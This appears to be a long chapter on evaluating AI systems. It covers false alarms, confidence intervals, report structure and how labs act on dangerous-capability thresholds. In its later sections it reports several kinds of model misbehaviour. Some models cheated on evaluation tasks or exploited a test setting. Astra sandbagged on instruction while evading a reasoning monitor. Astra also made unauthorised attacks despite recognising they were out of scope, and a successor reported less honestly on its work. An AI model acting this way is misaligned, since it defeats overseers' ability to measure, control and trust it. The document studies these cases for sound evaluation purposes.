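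Minimums have drawbacks too. A system with a score of 69 fails and one with 71 passes, even if the test can't reliably distinguish them. Also, several systems may pass, so the company needs another rule to choose among them. For its January decision, it will choose by price.

### False alarms from many checks

Each extra minimum is another chance to reject a good system by bad luck. Suppose a system's true score is 75 on every test, the minimum is 70, and each measured score has a standard error of three points. The system will fail any one test about 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance that it fails at least one is

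1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

A laboratory that delays a release after any failed check would therefore delay this perfectly acceptable system almost two times in three. After a few such delays, its staff may start to ignore failed checks, including the ones that matter. (If the tests tend to fail together, the chance of at least one false alarm is lower, though the average number is still one in 20 checks.)

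One remedy is to make each check more lenient. To bring the overall false-alarm rate down to 5%, the laboratory would have to cut the rate for each check to about 0.25% by lowering the minimum score from 70 to about 66.6. But a system with a true score of 65 on one of the tests would then pass it 30% of the time, up from 5%.

A better method is to repeat any failed check with new questions and count it as a failure only if the system fails again. The chance of failing twice by bad luck is 0.05², or 0.25%, so the overall false-alarm rate again falls to about 5%. A system with a true score of 65 now passes only about 9% of the time. This adds little work because the laboratory repeats only the failed checks. It has to set the number of attempts beforehand, since a bad system will eventually pass if the laboratory keeps repeating the check. It also shouldn't wait for a second failure when the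 first is conclusive, such as when the system produces working instructions for a weapon.

### One number or a profile

In *Successful language model evals* (2024), Jason Wei, an AI researcher who built two widely used benchmarks, argues that an evaluation should have a single-number metric. He calls an evaluation successful if breakthrough papers use it and the research community trusts it, and he couldn't think of a great one without such a metric. He considers the first version of HELM a great effort but thinks it had far too many metrics and subsets. An overly complicated evaluation, he argues, is hard to understand and gets used less.

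This is a good argument about how to get researchers to adopt a benchmark, but adoption is a different goal from making the right decision. Wei also wants one number for each benchmark, which is different from one number for each model. He writes in the same essay that no single evaluation adequately evaluates language models.

A profile lists the scores separately, so it can show when models with the same total have different strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compares pairs of models with similar overall accuracy. The median gap was 1.2 points overall but about five points on individual skills. Some of the larger gap is probably chance, because each skill has fewer questions. With 200 questions per skill and accuracy around 70%, two equally good models that answered independently would differ by almost four points on average. A buyer should therefore check how many questions each score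 in a profile is based on before acting on it.

Even people who build single-number indices accept that these measures leave things out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind Epoch AI's index, says that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. Epoch also warns that a specialised model may score low on the index despite being very good in its own field. A hospital that ranked models by the index could therefore miss the best one for reading scans.

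A single number is useful when people have to compare many systems quickly or over a long period. A developer can't study the profiles of several hundred training runs, and a researcher tracking progress over five years needs a scale that outlasts individual benchmarks. A buyer with 50 candidates can use an index to shorten the list, provided that none of the systems is specialized.

A profile of separate scores is better than a single combined score when people will use the model for different jobs, since each can look at the scores that concern them. It is also better for decisions about release or access. If a laboratory averaged its safety tests, a good score on handling personal data could offset a bad score on refusing to help with biological weapons. The laboratory needs a separate minimum score for each serious risk and a rule for repeating failed checks.

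A buyer who needs a model for one job can often construct a better single number than any general index. The insurance company can calculate the net saving per reply by converting the staff time saved into dollars and subtracting what the model costs to run. It can then choose the model with the highest net saving among those that pass its test for false promises.

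## Reporting results to someone who must decide

By late February the insurance company's testers will have four weeks of pilot data, a net saving per reply for each model and a long file of logs. The head of customer service has to decide by 1 March and may spend ten minutes on their report. The testers know far more about the pilot than she does, so they have to work out what she needs to know about it.

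### The order of a report

Testers often write in the order in which they worked, from the data through the method to the findings. A decision-maker needs something closer to the reverse:

1. the decision, who will make it and when, and the question behind the test
2. the answer, with its uncertainty
3. what would change the answer
4. what the testers tested, and how
5. what they didn't test
6. who ran the test and who paid for it

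The testers can copy the first item from the decision table, including the rule she fixed in advance. The answer should then show whether the result meets that rule. For example, "Model B saved 2.3 minutes per reply (90% interval 2.1 to 2.5), which meets the two-minute rule" gives her something to act on, unlike "Model B performed strongly."

Testers can look for the assumption that would need to change the least to alter the answer. Model B's saving of 2.3 minutes depends on staff checking each draft in a minute. If checking took 80 seconds, the saving would fall below two minutes. The head of customer service may know something the testers don't, such as that ten new staff start in April and will probably check more slowly. Caveats like the one about checking time belong right after the answer, because readers who stop early won't reach a section on limitations.

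The description of the method should include the model's exact version, the date, the harness and its settings, the number of questions and runs, how the testers marked the answers, and how hard they worked on elicitation (getting the model's best performance). It should also include how many versions or prompts they tried, since the best of many results is partly luck.

The funder can usually be named at the end. But if the vendor paid for the test or could have stopped its publication, that should be disclosed alongside the answer, because it affects how much readers should trust the rest.

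### What published forms ask for

Several groups have published forms or guidance for reporting AI evaluations. One example, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), draws on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff, and on 730 recommendations extracted from 52 papers on evaluation practice. Its checklist covers which concrete decisions the results inform and "what outcomes would trigger specific actions", such as releasing a model or stepping up monitoring. It also covers the audience and the uses they should avoid. These items are proposals and may change, because the team plans to put them to a panel of experts.

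The team also runs a public website that fills in cards automatically from existing sources, because evaluators rarely use forms they have to complete by hand. The drawback is that the website's fields, which include a benchmark's goal, audience and out-of-scope uses, omit the decision that a particular test informed. Whoever commissioned the test has to supply that.

The cards do make it easier to see which result a headline score refers to. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" comes from one organisation's run of MATH-500, a 500-question version of the benchmark. Each card also has two views of the same record. Researchers see the settings and the missing fields, while other readers see a plain-language summary of what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and who it is for. An evaluator writing for both a manager and her engineers could do the same with a short report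 and an appendix.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in early 2026, introduces AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. The draft's reporting section covers statistical analysis, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims. NIST's *New Report*, also from early 2026, introduces AI 800-3, which covers the statistics and recommends that evaluators define which kind of accuracy they are estimating and disclose their assumptions.

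*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers only tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting these tests, with examples of excellent reporting, so that outsiders have enough information to judge how good a test was. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with chosen organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. More detailed public reports would let other experts suggest improvements too.

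| Form | Tests covered | What a decision-maker can get from it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | AI evaluations in general | The decision, the planned actions and the uses to avoid | Proposed checklist, with a working website that covers part of it |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks of language models | Uncertainty, test details and qualified claims | Voluntary practices, published as a draft in January 2026 |
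| AI 800-3 | Benchmarks | An interval that matches the claim | Statistical methods, published in February 2026 |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Enough detail for an expert to judge the test | First version, published in 2025 |

An evaluator can complete a reporting form without explaining what the result means. *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to specify their purpose before a test and refer to it in their report, but it leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. An evaluator could follow it carefully and still not tell the insurance company whether to buy the model.

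### How much developers report

Most published results lack much of the information that these forms call for. *Evaluation Cards* applied its form to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the form calls for. Some of the missing information may exist in places that the project's software didn't search, so the true gaps could be smaller.

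Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in just over half of cases. On MMLU-Pro, three sources report scores of 76.4%, 70.4% and 12.0% for the open model QwQ-32B. A buyer who saw only one of these scores would have no reason to suspect that the others existed.

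In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored reporting on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. They covered 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by third parties. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

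This comparison probably makes the third parties look better than they are. The researchers found third-party work by searching for evaluations on these subjects, whereas a developer that said nothing about a subject scored 0 for it. The researchers also measured how much a report disclosed, and a detailed report can describe a bad test. Still, an average of 0.77 is low, since a vague mention of each subject would score higher.

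Some developers have also become less open. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, so a lack of methods can't be the only reason for missing results. One person at a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

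A buyer can affect a vendor's business metrics, so the insurance company could require a completed report before signing a contract and disregard any score reported without its harness and settings. A small customer may have too little influence for this to work and would then have to run its own test or find an independent one.

### Putting the uncertainty into numbers

Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions, and one scores 82% while the other scores 79%. If a reader has only these scores, the standard error of the difference is

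√(0.82 × 0.18/200 + 0.79 × 0.21/200) = 0.040,

or 4.0 percentage points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about −5 to 11 points. The first model may be much better or somewhat worse.

As in the earlier item-by-item comparison, an evaluator who has the result for each question can do better. Suppose that the first model alone was right on 14 questions and the second alone on 8. With a wins for one model, b for the other and n questions, the standard error is

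√(a + b − (a − b)²/n)/n = √(22 − 36/200)/200 = 0.023,

and the interval runs from about −2 to 8 points. The lead is still 3 points, but the interval is narrower. Publishing the results item by item therefore helps readers even if they never look at a single question.

Even when the interval includes zero, the models may differ in quality, and the lead is still evidence the buyer can use. If she had no other reason to prefer either model, the chance that the first is better is about 78% using the scores alone and 90% using the paired results. If the models cost the same and she must buy one, she should take the leader. Suppose instead that the first model costs more and she needs a gain of at least two points to justify its price. The chance that it is that much better is only about two in three. She would not know these probabilities if the result were reported only as "not statistically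 significant."

Rare failures need a different calculation. If testers see no failures in n independent runs, a failure rate p is still plausible as long as a clean record would happen at least 5% of the time. The highest such rate solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A system with no failures in 100 runs could still have a failure rate as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to lower that limit to one in 1,000. A single failure in 100 runs would raise the limit from about 3% to about 4.7%.

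The runs also have to be independent. If testers run each of ten prompts ten times without a failure, and the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, they have only ten independent results. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 26%. "No failures in 100 runs" could describe this test or one with 100 different prompts, so the report should give both the number of prompts and the number of runs.

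### The questions in the test and questions like them

A report should also state which kind of accuracy an interval describes. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions. The intervals above for 82% and 79% describe generalized accuracy.

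The difference can be large. Let n be the number of questions and k the number of times the model answers each one. Let B be the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W the average variance between runs of the same question. The squared standard errors are

W/(nk) for benchmark accuracy, and

(B + W/k)/n for generalized accuracy.

If a model scores 80% on 200 questions, B and W must add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If B is 0.12 and W is 0.04, some questions are much harder for the model than others, but its results on each question are fairly consistent.

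| Runs per question | 95% interval for these 200 questions | 95% interval for questions like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% ± 2.8 points | 80% ± 5.5 points |
| 5 | 80% ± 1.2 points | 80% ± 5.0 points |
| 20 | 80% ± 0.6 points | 80% ± 4.8 points |

Repeating the same questions soon stops improving the estimate of how a model would do on similar questions outside the test. For a total of 1,000 answers, asking 1,000 different questions once each would give an interval of ±2.5 points, half as wide as the interval from asking 200 questions five times each.

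NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed questions in the benchmark, but not in generalized accuracy, which covers the wider class of questions like them. A maintainer checking whether a software update changed a model's answers may care only about the fixed questions. A buyer nearly always cares about the wider class, because her customers will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

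AI 800-3 also describes a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. In NIST's comparison of 22 language models, this method often gave narrower intervals, but it needs more assumptions. No calculation can show that the questions resemble the work. If the insurance company took its 1,000 questions from a mild winter, the interval for "questions like them" doesn't apply to questions that come in after a flood.

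How failures are distributed can matter as much as how many there are. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their scores varied more between questions. On formal logic questions, the reverse was true. The insurance company could give staff the kinds of question that a model always gets wrong, but it can't do that if the failures are unpredictable.

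Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times and reporting how much the results vary, along with the worst outcomes. In its tests of 14 leading models on agent tasks, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. It calls these findings preliminary because the tests used few benchmarks. It also suggests that claims specify whether a person will check the work, since an agent that is right 90% of the time may be fine as an assistant but unsuitable for working alone.

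### When a choice of method changes the headline

The intervals so far leave out uncertainty about the method, which can be much larger. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated.

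An evaluator can count a run in which the model cheated as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (4 of 7) if the evaluator leaves those runs out. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it is below 40 hours if cheating counts as failure and above 40 hours under the other two methods.

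How to score cheating depends on the decision. A buyer should count it as failure, because she doesn't get the work she wanted. If a laboratory worried about dangerous abilities does the same, it should also give the other figures, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. If the laboratory had promised extra safeguards at 40 hours, whether it had to add them would depend on the scoring rule. METR had also warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher figures mainly show that the model may be beyond the test's range.

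The harness can have a similar effect. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% on another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context during a long task.

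Both scores are correct. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and anyone comparing Astra with a rival should use it. A company that plans to run Astra with OpenAI's features may learn more from the 99.9%. Comparing that 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard harness would be a mistake.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always mark different models' answers in the same way, but decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. Evaluators learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that suits it badly.

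When several methods are defensible, a report should give the result under each and say which one the testers chose before seeing any scores. If every method leads to the same decision, one sentence saying so is enough. If they lead to different decisions, the report should tell the decision-maker this before anything else about the test.

### What a difference in scores means

A reader who knows the interval and the harness can still misjudge the size of a gain. A benchmark score is the share of a particular set of questions that a model answers correctly, so equal gains in points may not be equal gains in ability.

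Suppose every question in a benchmark is equally hard, and each improvement to a model doubles its odds of answering correctly. A model that starts at 50% will then score 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The first improvement adds 17 points and the fourth only five, so a graph of the scores would seem to show progress slowing. It is hard to judge whether progress has slowed, partly because treating each doubling of the odds as an equal gain in ability is a convention.

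The mix of questions also distorts the scale. If 40 of 200 questions depend on reading the same kind of table, a model that learns to read it can gain 20 percentage points. Someone who sees only the total may think the model has improved at everything. The report should identify which questions account for a large gain.

A gain of a few points can also have large consequences. If a job has ten independent steps that must all succeed, a model that gets 80% of steps right will finish the job 11% of the time. At 90% it will finish 35% of the time, and at 99% it will finish 90% of the time. Going from 90% to 99% per step therefore raises the completion rate by 55 points, more than twice the 24 points gained by going from 80% to 90%.

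Testers can avoid much of this confusion by converting scores into units the decision-maker already uses, such as staff minutes, dollars or wrong letters per 1,000. These units support statements like "twice as much", which benchmark points usually don't. Where no such unit exists, the decision-maker may learn more from comparing a few typical answers from each model side by side than from the difference between their scores.

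### A one-line claim rewritten

Suppose the insurance company has bought Model B, and the vendor announces that Version 2 answers 87% of insurance questions correctly, up from 85%. The head of customer service can't tell from this whether to accept the update. The report below, whose facts and figures are all invented, could help her decide.

> **Should the company accept version 2 of Model B? (Invented example)**
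>
> **Decision.** The head of customer service must choose by 20 April. She will stay on version 1 if accuracy on the company's 1,000 past questions falls by more than three points, or if an earlier failure returns.
>
> **Answer.** The company should accept version 2 but keep checking every reply. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.4%, or about 24 fewer wrong drafts per 1,000. The 95% interval for the gain on similar questions is 0.4 to 4.4 points. No earlier failure returned when the team ran 40 old prompts ten times each, but this result is still consistent with an average failure rate of about 0.7% on those prompts.
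>
> **What would change the answer.** Version 2 got 96 of 120 storm-damage questions right, and version 1 got 103. The drop may be due to chance (95% interval for the change: −12 to 1 points), especially as the team compared ten subjects. Testing 200 new storm questions would take two days and is worth doing before the autumn.
>
> **What the team tested.** Both versions answered each of the 1,000 questions once on 14 April, in the same harness and with the same settings. Software marked the answers. A claims manager re-marked 50 at random and disagreed with two of the marks.
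>
> **What the team did not test.** The team did not measure how long staff need to check the new drafts. It also did not test messages with photographs or new attempts to provoke false promises. Nobody should use this result to decide whether to send replies unchecked.
>
> **Who ran and paid for the test.** The company's own testing team ran the test, and the company paid for staff time. The vendor provided free use of version 2 but did not choose the questions or see this report in advance.

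## Acting on results at a safety threshold

If version 2 of Model B performs badly, the head of customer service can return to version 1 and apologise to a few customers. A laboratory that releases a model able to break into well-protected computers may not be able to undo the harm, most of which will fall on other people. Several laboratories have therefore written down the level of capability at which they will add safeguards, limit access or withhold a model.

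### From a capability to a safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement (AI systems speeding up AI research), and sets two capability levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process without human intervention. A model that reaches either level needs matching safeguards before release. If it reaches Critical in cybersecurity, it needs them even while only OpenAI's staff use it.

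These definitions are too broad for a quick test to measure directly. A laboratory trial with novices comes closest, but it takes months. OpenAI therefore also uses sets of questions, each with an "indicative threshold" based on experts' scores. It used four of these sets for the High level in biology.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
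| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge of laboratory work (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may be saturated and that laboratory trials could still change the conclusion.

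Astra's result on the tacit knowledge test depends on how testers count refusals. The two scores imply that it answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. Astra scores well below the threshold if refusals count as wrong and above it if they count as correct. Leaving refusals out gives 38/44, or 86%. A refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, and a user who got round the refusal might obtain the answer. Counting refusals as correct is therefore sensible in a test of danger, but it would make no sense for a buyer who wanted the answers.

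### What a negative result is worth

OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra fell short of Critical in biology. This calls for a rule-out evaluation, a test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Such a test is hard to design because a model that has the capability can still fail if the testers write a poor prompt, allow too little time or leave out a tool that an attacker would have. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

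Let c be the chance, before the test, that the model has the capability. Let d be the chance that the test detects a capability that is there, and f the chance of a false alarm. After a negative result, the chance that the model is capable is

c(1 − d) / (c(1 − d) + (1 − c)(1 − f)).

Suppose c is 20% and f is 2%.

| Chance that the test detects the capability | Chance that the model is capable after a negative result | After a positive result |
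|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.3% | 88% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 92% |

A positive result from the weaker test is almost as convincing as one from the stronger test, but a negative result is much less convincing because the weaker test misses four in ten capable models.

Whether 9% is low enough depends on the break-even chance, which is the chance of the model being capable above which the laboratory should add extra safeguards. If a capable model without them would do 50 times as much harm as they cost, and they would prevent all of it, the break-even chance is 2%. The laboratory could then skip the safeguards after a negative result on the stronger test, but not after one on the weaker test.

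A second test helps if it can catch what the first one missed. If two independent tests each detect the capability 60% of the time and both are negative, the chance that the model has the capability falls to 4%. If both tests use the same poor prompt and miss the same models, the chance stays close to 9%.

Testers can estimate d by running a test on models that already have the capability, including models that try to hide it. OpenAI did something similar by telling Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Astra's accuracy on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught the sandbagging on fewer than 11% of the questions where it occurred. The monitor had caught nearly all sandbagging by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably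 catch covert sandbagging.

The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed to, but not that it does so uninstructed. Even a small chance of sandbagging weakens a good test. If a capable model would successfully hide its ability one time in ten, a test that would otherwise detect the ability 95% of the time has a detection rate d of 0.855. A negative result then leaves a 3.6% chance that the model has the ability, instead of 1.3%.

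For Astra's biology tests at the Critical level, nobody knows d. The four tests asked Astra to predict such things as which mutations would appear in a virus that infects bacteria, and it missed the indicative threshold on all of them. These tasks stand in for designing a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI set three of the four thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and says that setting them is difficult. A model could perhaps be dangerous without reaching them.

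OpenAI is retiring an older test for the Critical level that had a more basic fault. The model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. The correct number was always one, and some earlier versions of the model inferred this from a setting in the test environment with "single_true" in its name. With that information, a model could score 20% by guessing. The indicative threshold was 30%, and Astra scored 0%.

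### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

Four decisions from August and September 2026 show how laboratories acted on such evidence.

| Model and date | What testers measured | What the laboratory concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August | Coding and cyber skills, in early internal tests | It could not rule out Critical | Tightened security and paused internal work that fell short of the new rules |
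| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September | Attacks on recent software flaws, a browser and an operating system | Critical | Announced a release with new safeguards and restricted access to advanced cyber work |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Biology, AI research, cyber skills and alignment | Below the thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research | Released it with safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Staying within its authorised task and reporting honestly on its work | Below the standard for release | Shelved the October release |

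OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) in August, within days of the tests and the day after it reached its conclusion. It didn't wait to show that Astra was Critical. *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a similar default that OpenAI had already used for the High level, which was to plan as though each new model could reach it. This approach seems right when the early tests are weak. Waiting for a firm finding would have left Astra under looser security for another 25 days, while a false alarm would have caused some delay.

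A model meets the cybersecurity definition of Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) first reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI gave this score limited weight because Astra might have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled another from 2024 and used that one instead. OpenAI then built a new set of 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

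The most convincing tests had no prepared answers. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours it broke into a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours it broke into the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

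Irregular, an outside laboratory, reported weaker results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI's own expert tests covered two targets, and people can reasonably disagree about whether two counts as "many". Choosing the stricter label was still sensible, because a wrong "Critical" label mostly causes delay and inconvenience.

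Despite the label, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September because it judged the safeguards sufficient, so the tests of the safeguards mattered as much as the tests of the model. When tested with attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have about a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once in ten tries, which is why OpenAI adds classifiers, monitoring and account bans. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work.

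An internal advisory group recommended the release, and OpenAI's leadership approved it. The company that built the model also judged whether it was safe enough, although outsiders supplied some of the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also stop users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

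### Two tests of the same behaviour

OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute got opposite results when they tested whether Astra stays within its instructions. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks, with tempting targets nearby that the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

In the institute's simulations, Astra carried out an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway. Neither test used OpenAI's normal safeguards, and the institute noted that Astra may have acted differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

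Both results can be true, because the situations differed. OpenAI had modelled its test on a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. Good behaviour in a copy of one incident is weak evidence about behaviour in other situations. OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card on 9 September.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, not because it had reached a new level of capability. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less inclined than earlier ones to give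 up on hard tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would continue without permission.

The public knows much less about this decision than about the release of GPT-6 Astra. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but the reports don't name the evaluations. Without the names, the scores or the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a fixed rule or made a judgement, or whether it would do the same again. Still, the decision shows that internal tests can stop a commercially important release.

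### What Anthropic's findings rest on

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers two levels of biological and chemical capability, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It bases this mainly on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2.

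The argument can be no stronger than the earlier finding about Mythos 5.1. A chain of such comparisons can also hide gradual change. If each model scored three points higher on the relevant tests than the one before, and testers compared only those two, five releases would add 15 points while each comparison showed a gain of only three. Testers could avoid this by comparing every new model with the same earlier model.

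Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of its development work. The company reports that Opus 5.5 is far from being able to replace its researchers and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling due to AI. Applying the threshold requires judging how much of any speed-up comes from AI rather than from new staff, more computing power or an easier project.

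Anthropic describes outside testing by METR (2026) as consistent with its finding, but the testing was narrower than that might suggest. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It looked for evidence about AI research and did not set out to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR was unpaid and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

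Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of cyberattack, but it still applied strict limits. Without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and plans to give verified professionals wider access.

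Judgement has become more important partly because models have become too capable for the tests. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post about the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, notes that the model scored about 100% on the cyber benchmark Cybench and that Anthropic admitted current benchmarks could no longer track progress. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are saturated and that the company is "going on vibes". That is a little harsh, since a comparison with a well-studied model is evidence, though outsiders find it harder to check than a score.

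### When the rule changes and the tests stay

A laboratory can keep all its tests but change how it acts on the results. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

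Suppose a model crosses a threshold, its safeguards are inadequate and a rival is close behind. The earlier policy called for a pause, but the new one allows work to continue. The test is as accurate as before, but it is less useful for deciding whether to pause because a bad result no longer settles the matter. The result can still affect which safeguards the laboratory builds.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful laboratory stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But most laboratories in a close race can say they lack a significant lead, so the condition may excuse all of them at once. Each laboratory also judges the size of its own lead.

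Anthropic also changed the wording of a threshold when version 3.3 of its policy redefined the danger from novel weapons, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Opus 4.8*. The threshold previously covered models that could significantly help people who wanted to make such weapons, but now covers models that could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. A model that saved a capable team a year of work without replacing any of its experts might meet the old definition but not the new one. Mowshowitz considers this a weakening, and objects that the system card called it a clarification when the policy itself called it a revision.

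Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. Revising a threshold can be right, since people learn more about what makes a weapon hard to build. But readers of the Opus 5.5 finding on CB-2 need to know which definition it uses. A laboratory could make this clear by judging the first model after any revision under both the old and new definitions and publishing both results.

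### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

People who favour fixed thresholds worry that a laboratory will interpret an ambiguous result in its own favour after spending heavily on a model. A threshold set a year earlier is harder to dismiss, gives engineers time to prepare safeguards, and lets outsiders see when a laboratory breaks its commitment.

Those who favour judgement reply that nobody can write a good threshold so far ahead. Tests saturate, and a number chosen by surveying 14 experts deserves only limited deference. A list of thresholds also omits dangers nobody foresaw. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over whether it stayed within scope, which was not one of the three capabilities in the company's framework. The forum post about Opus 4.6 notes that Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber risk at that time, but the company now limits cyber work.

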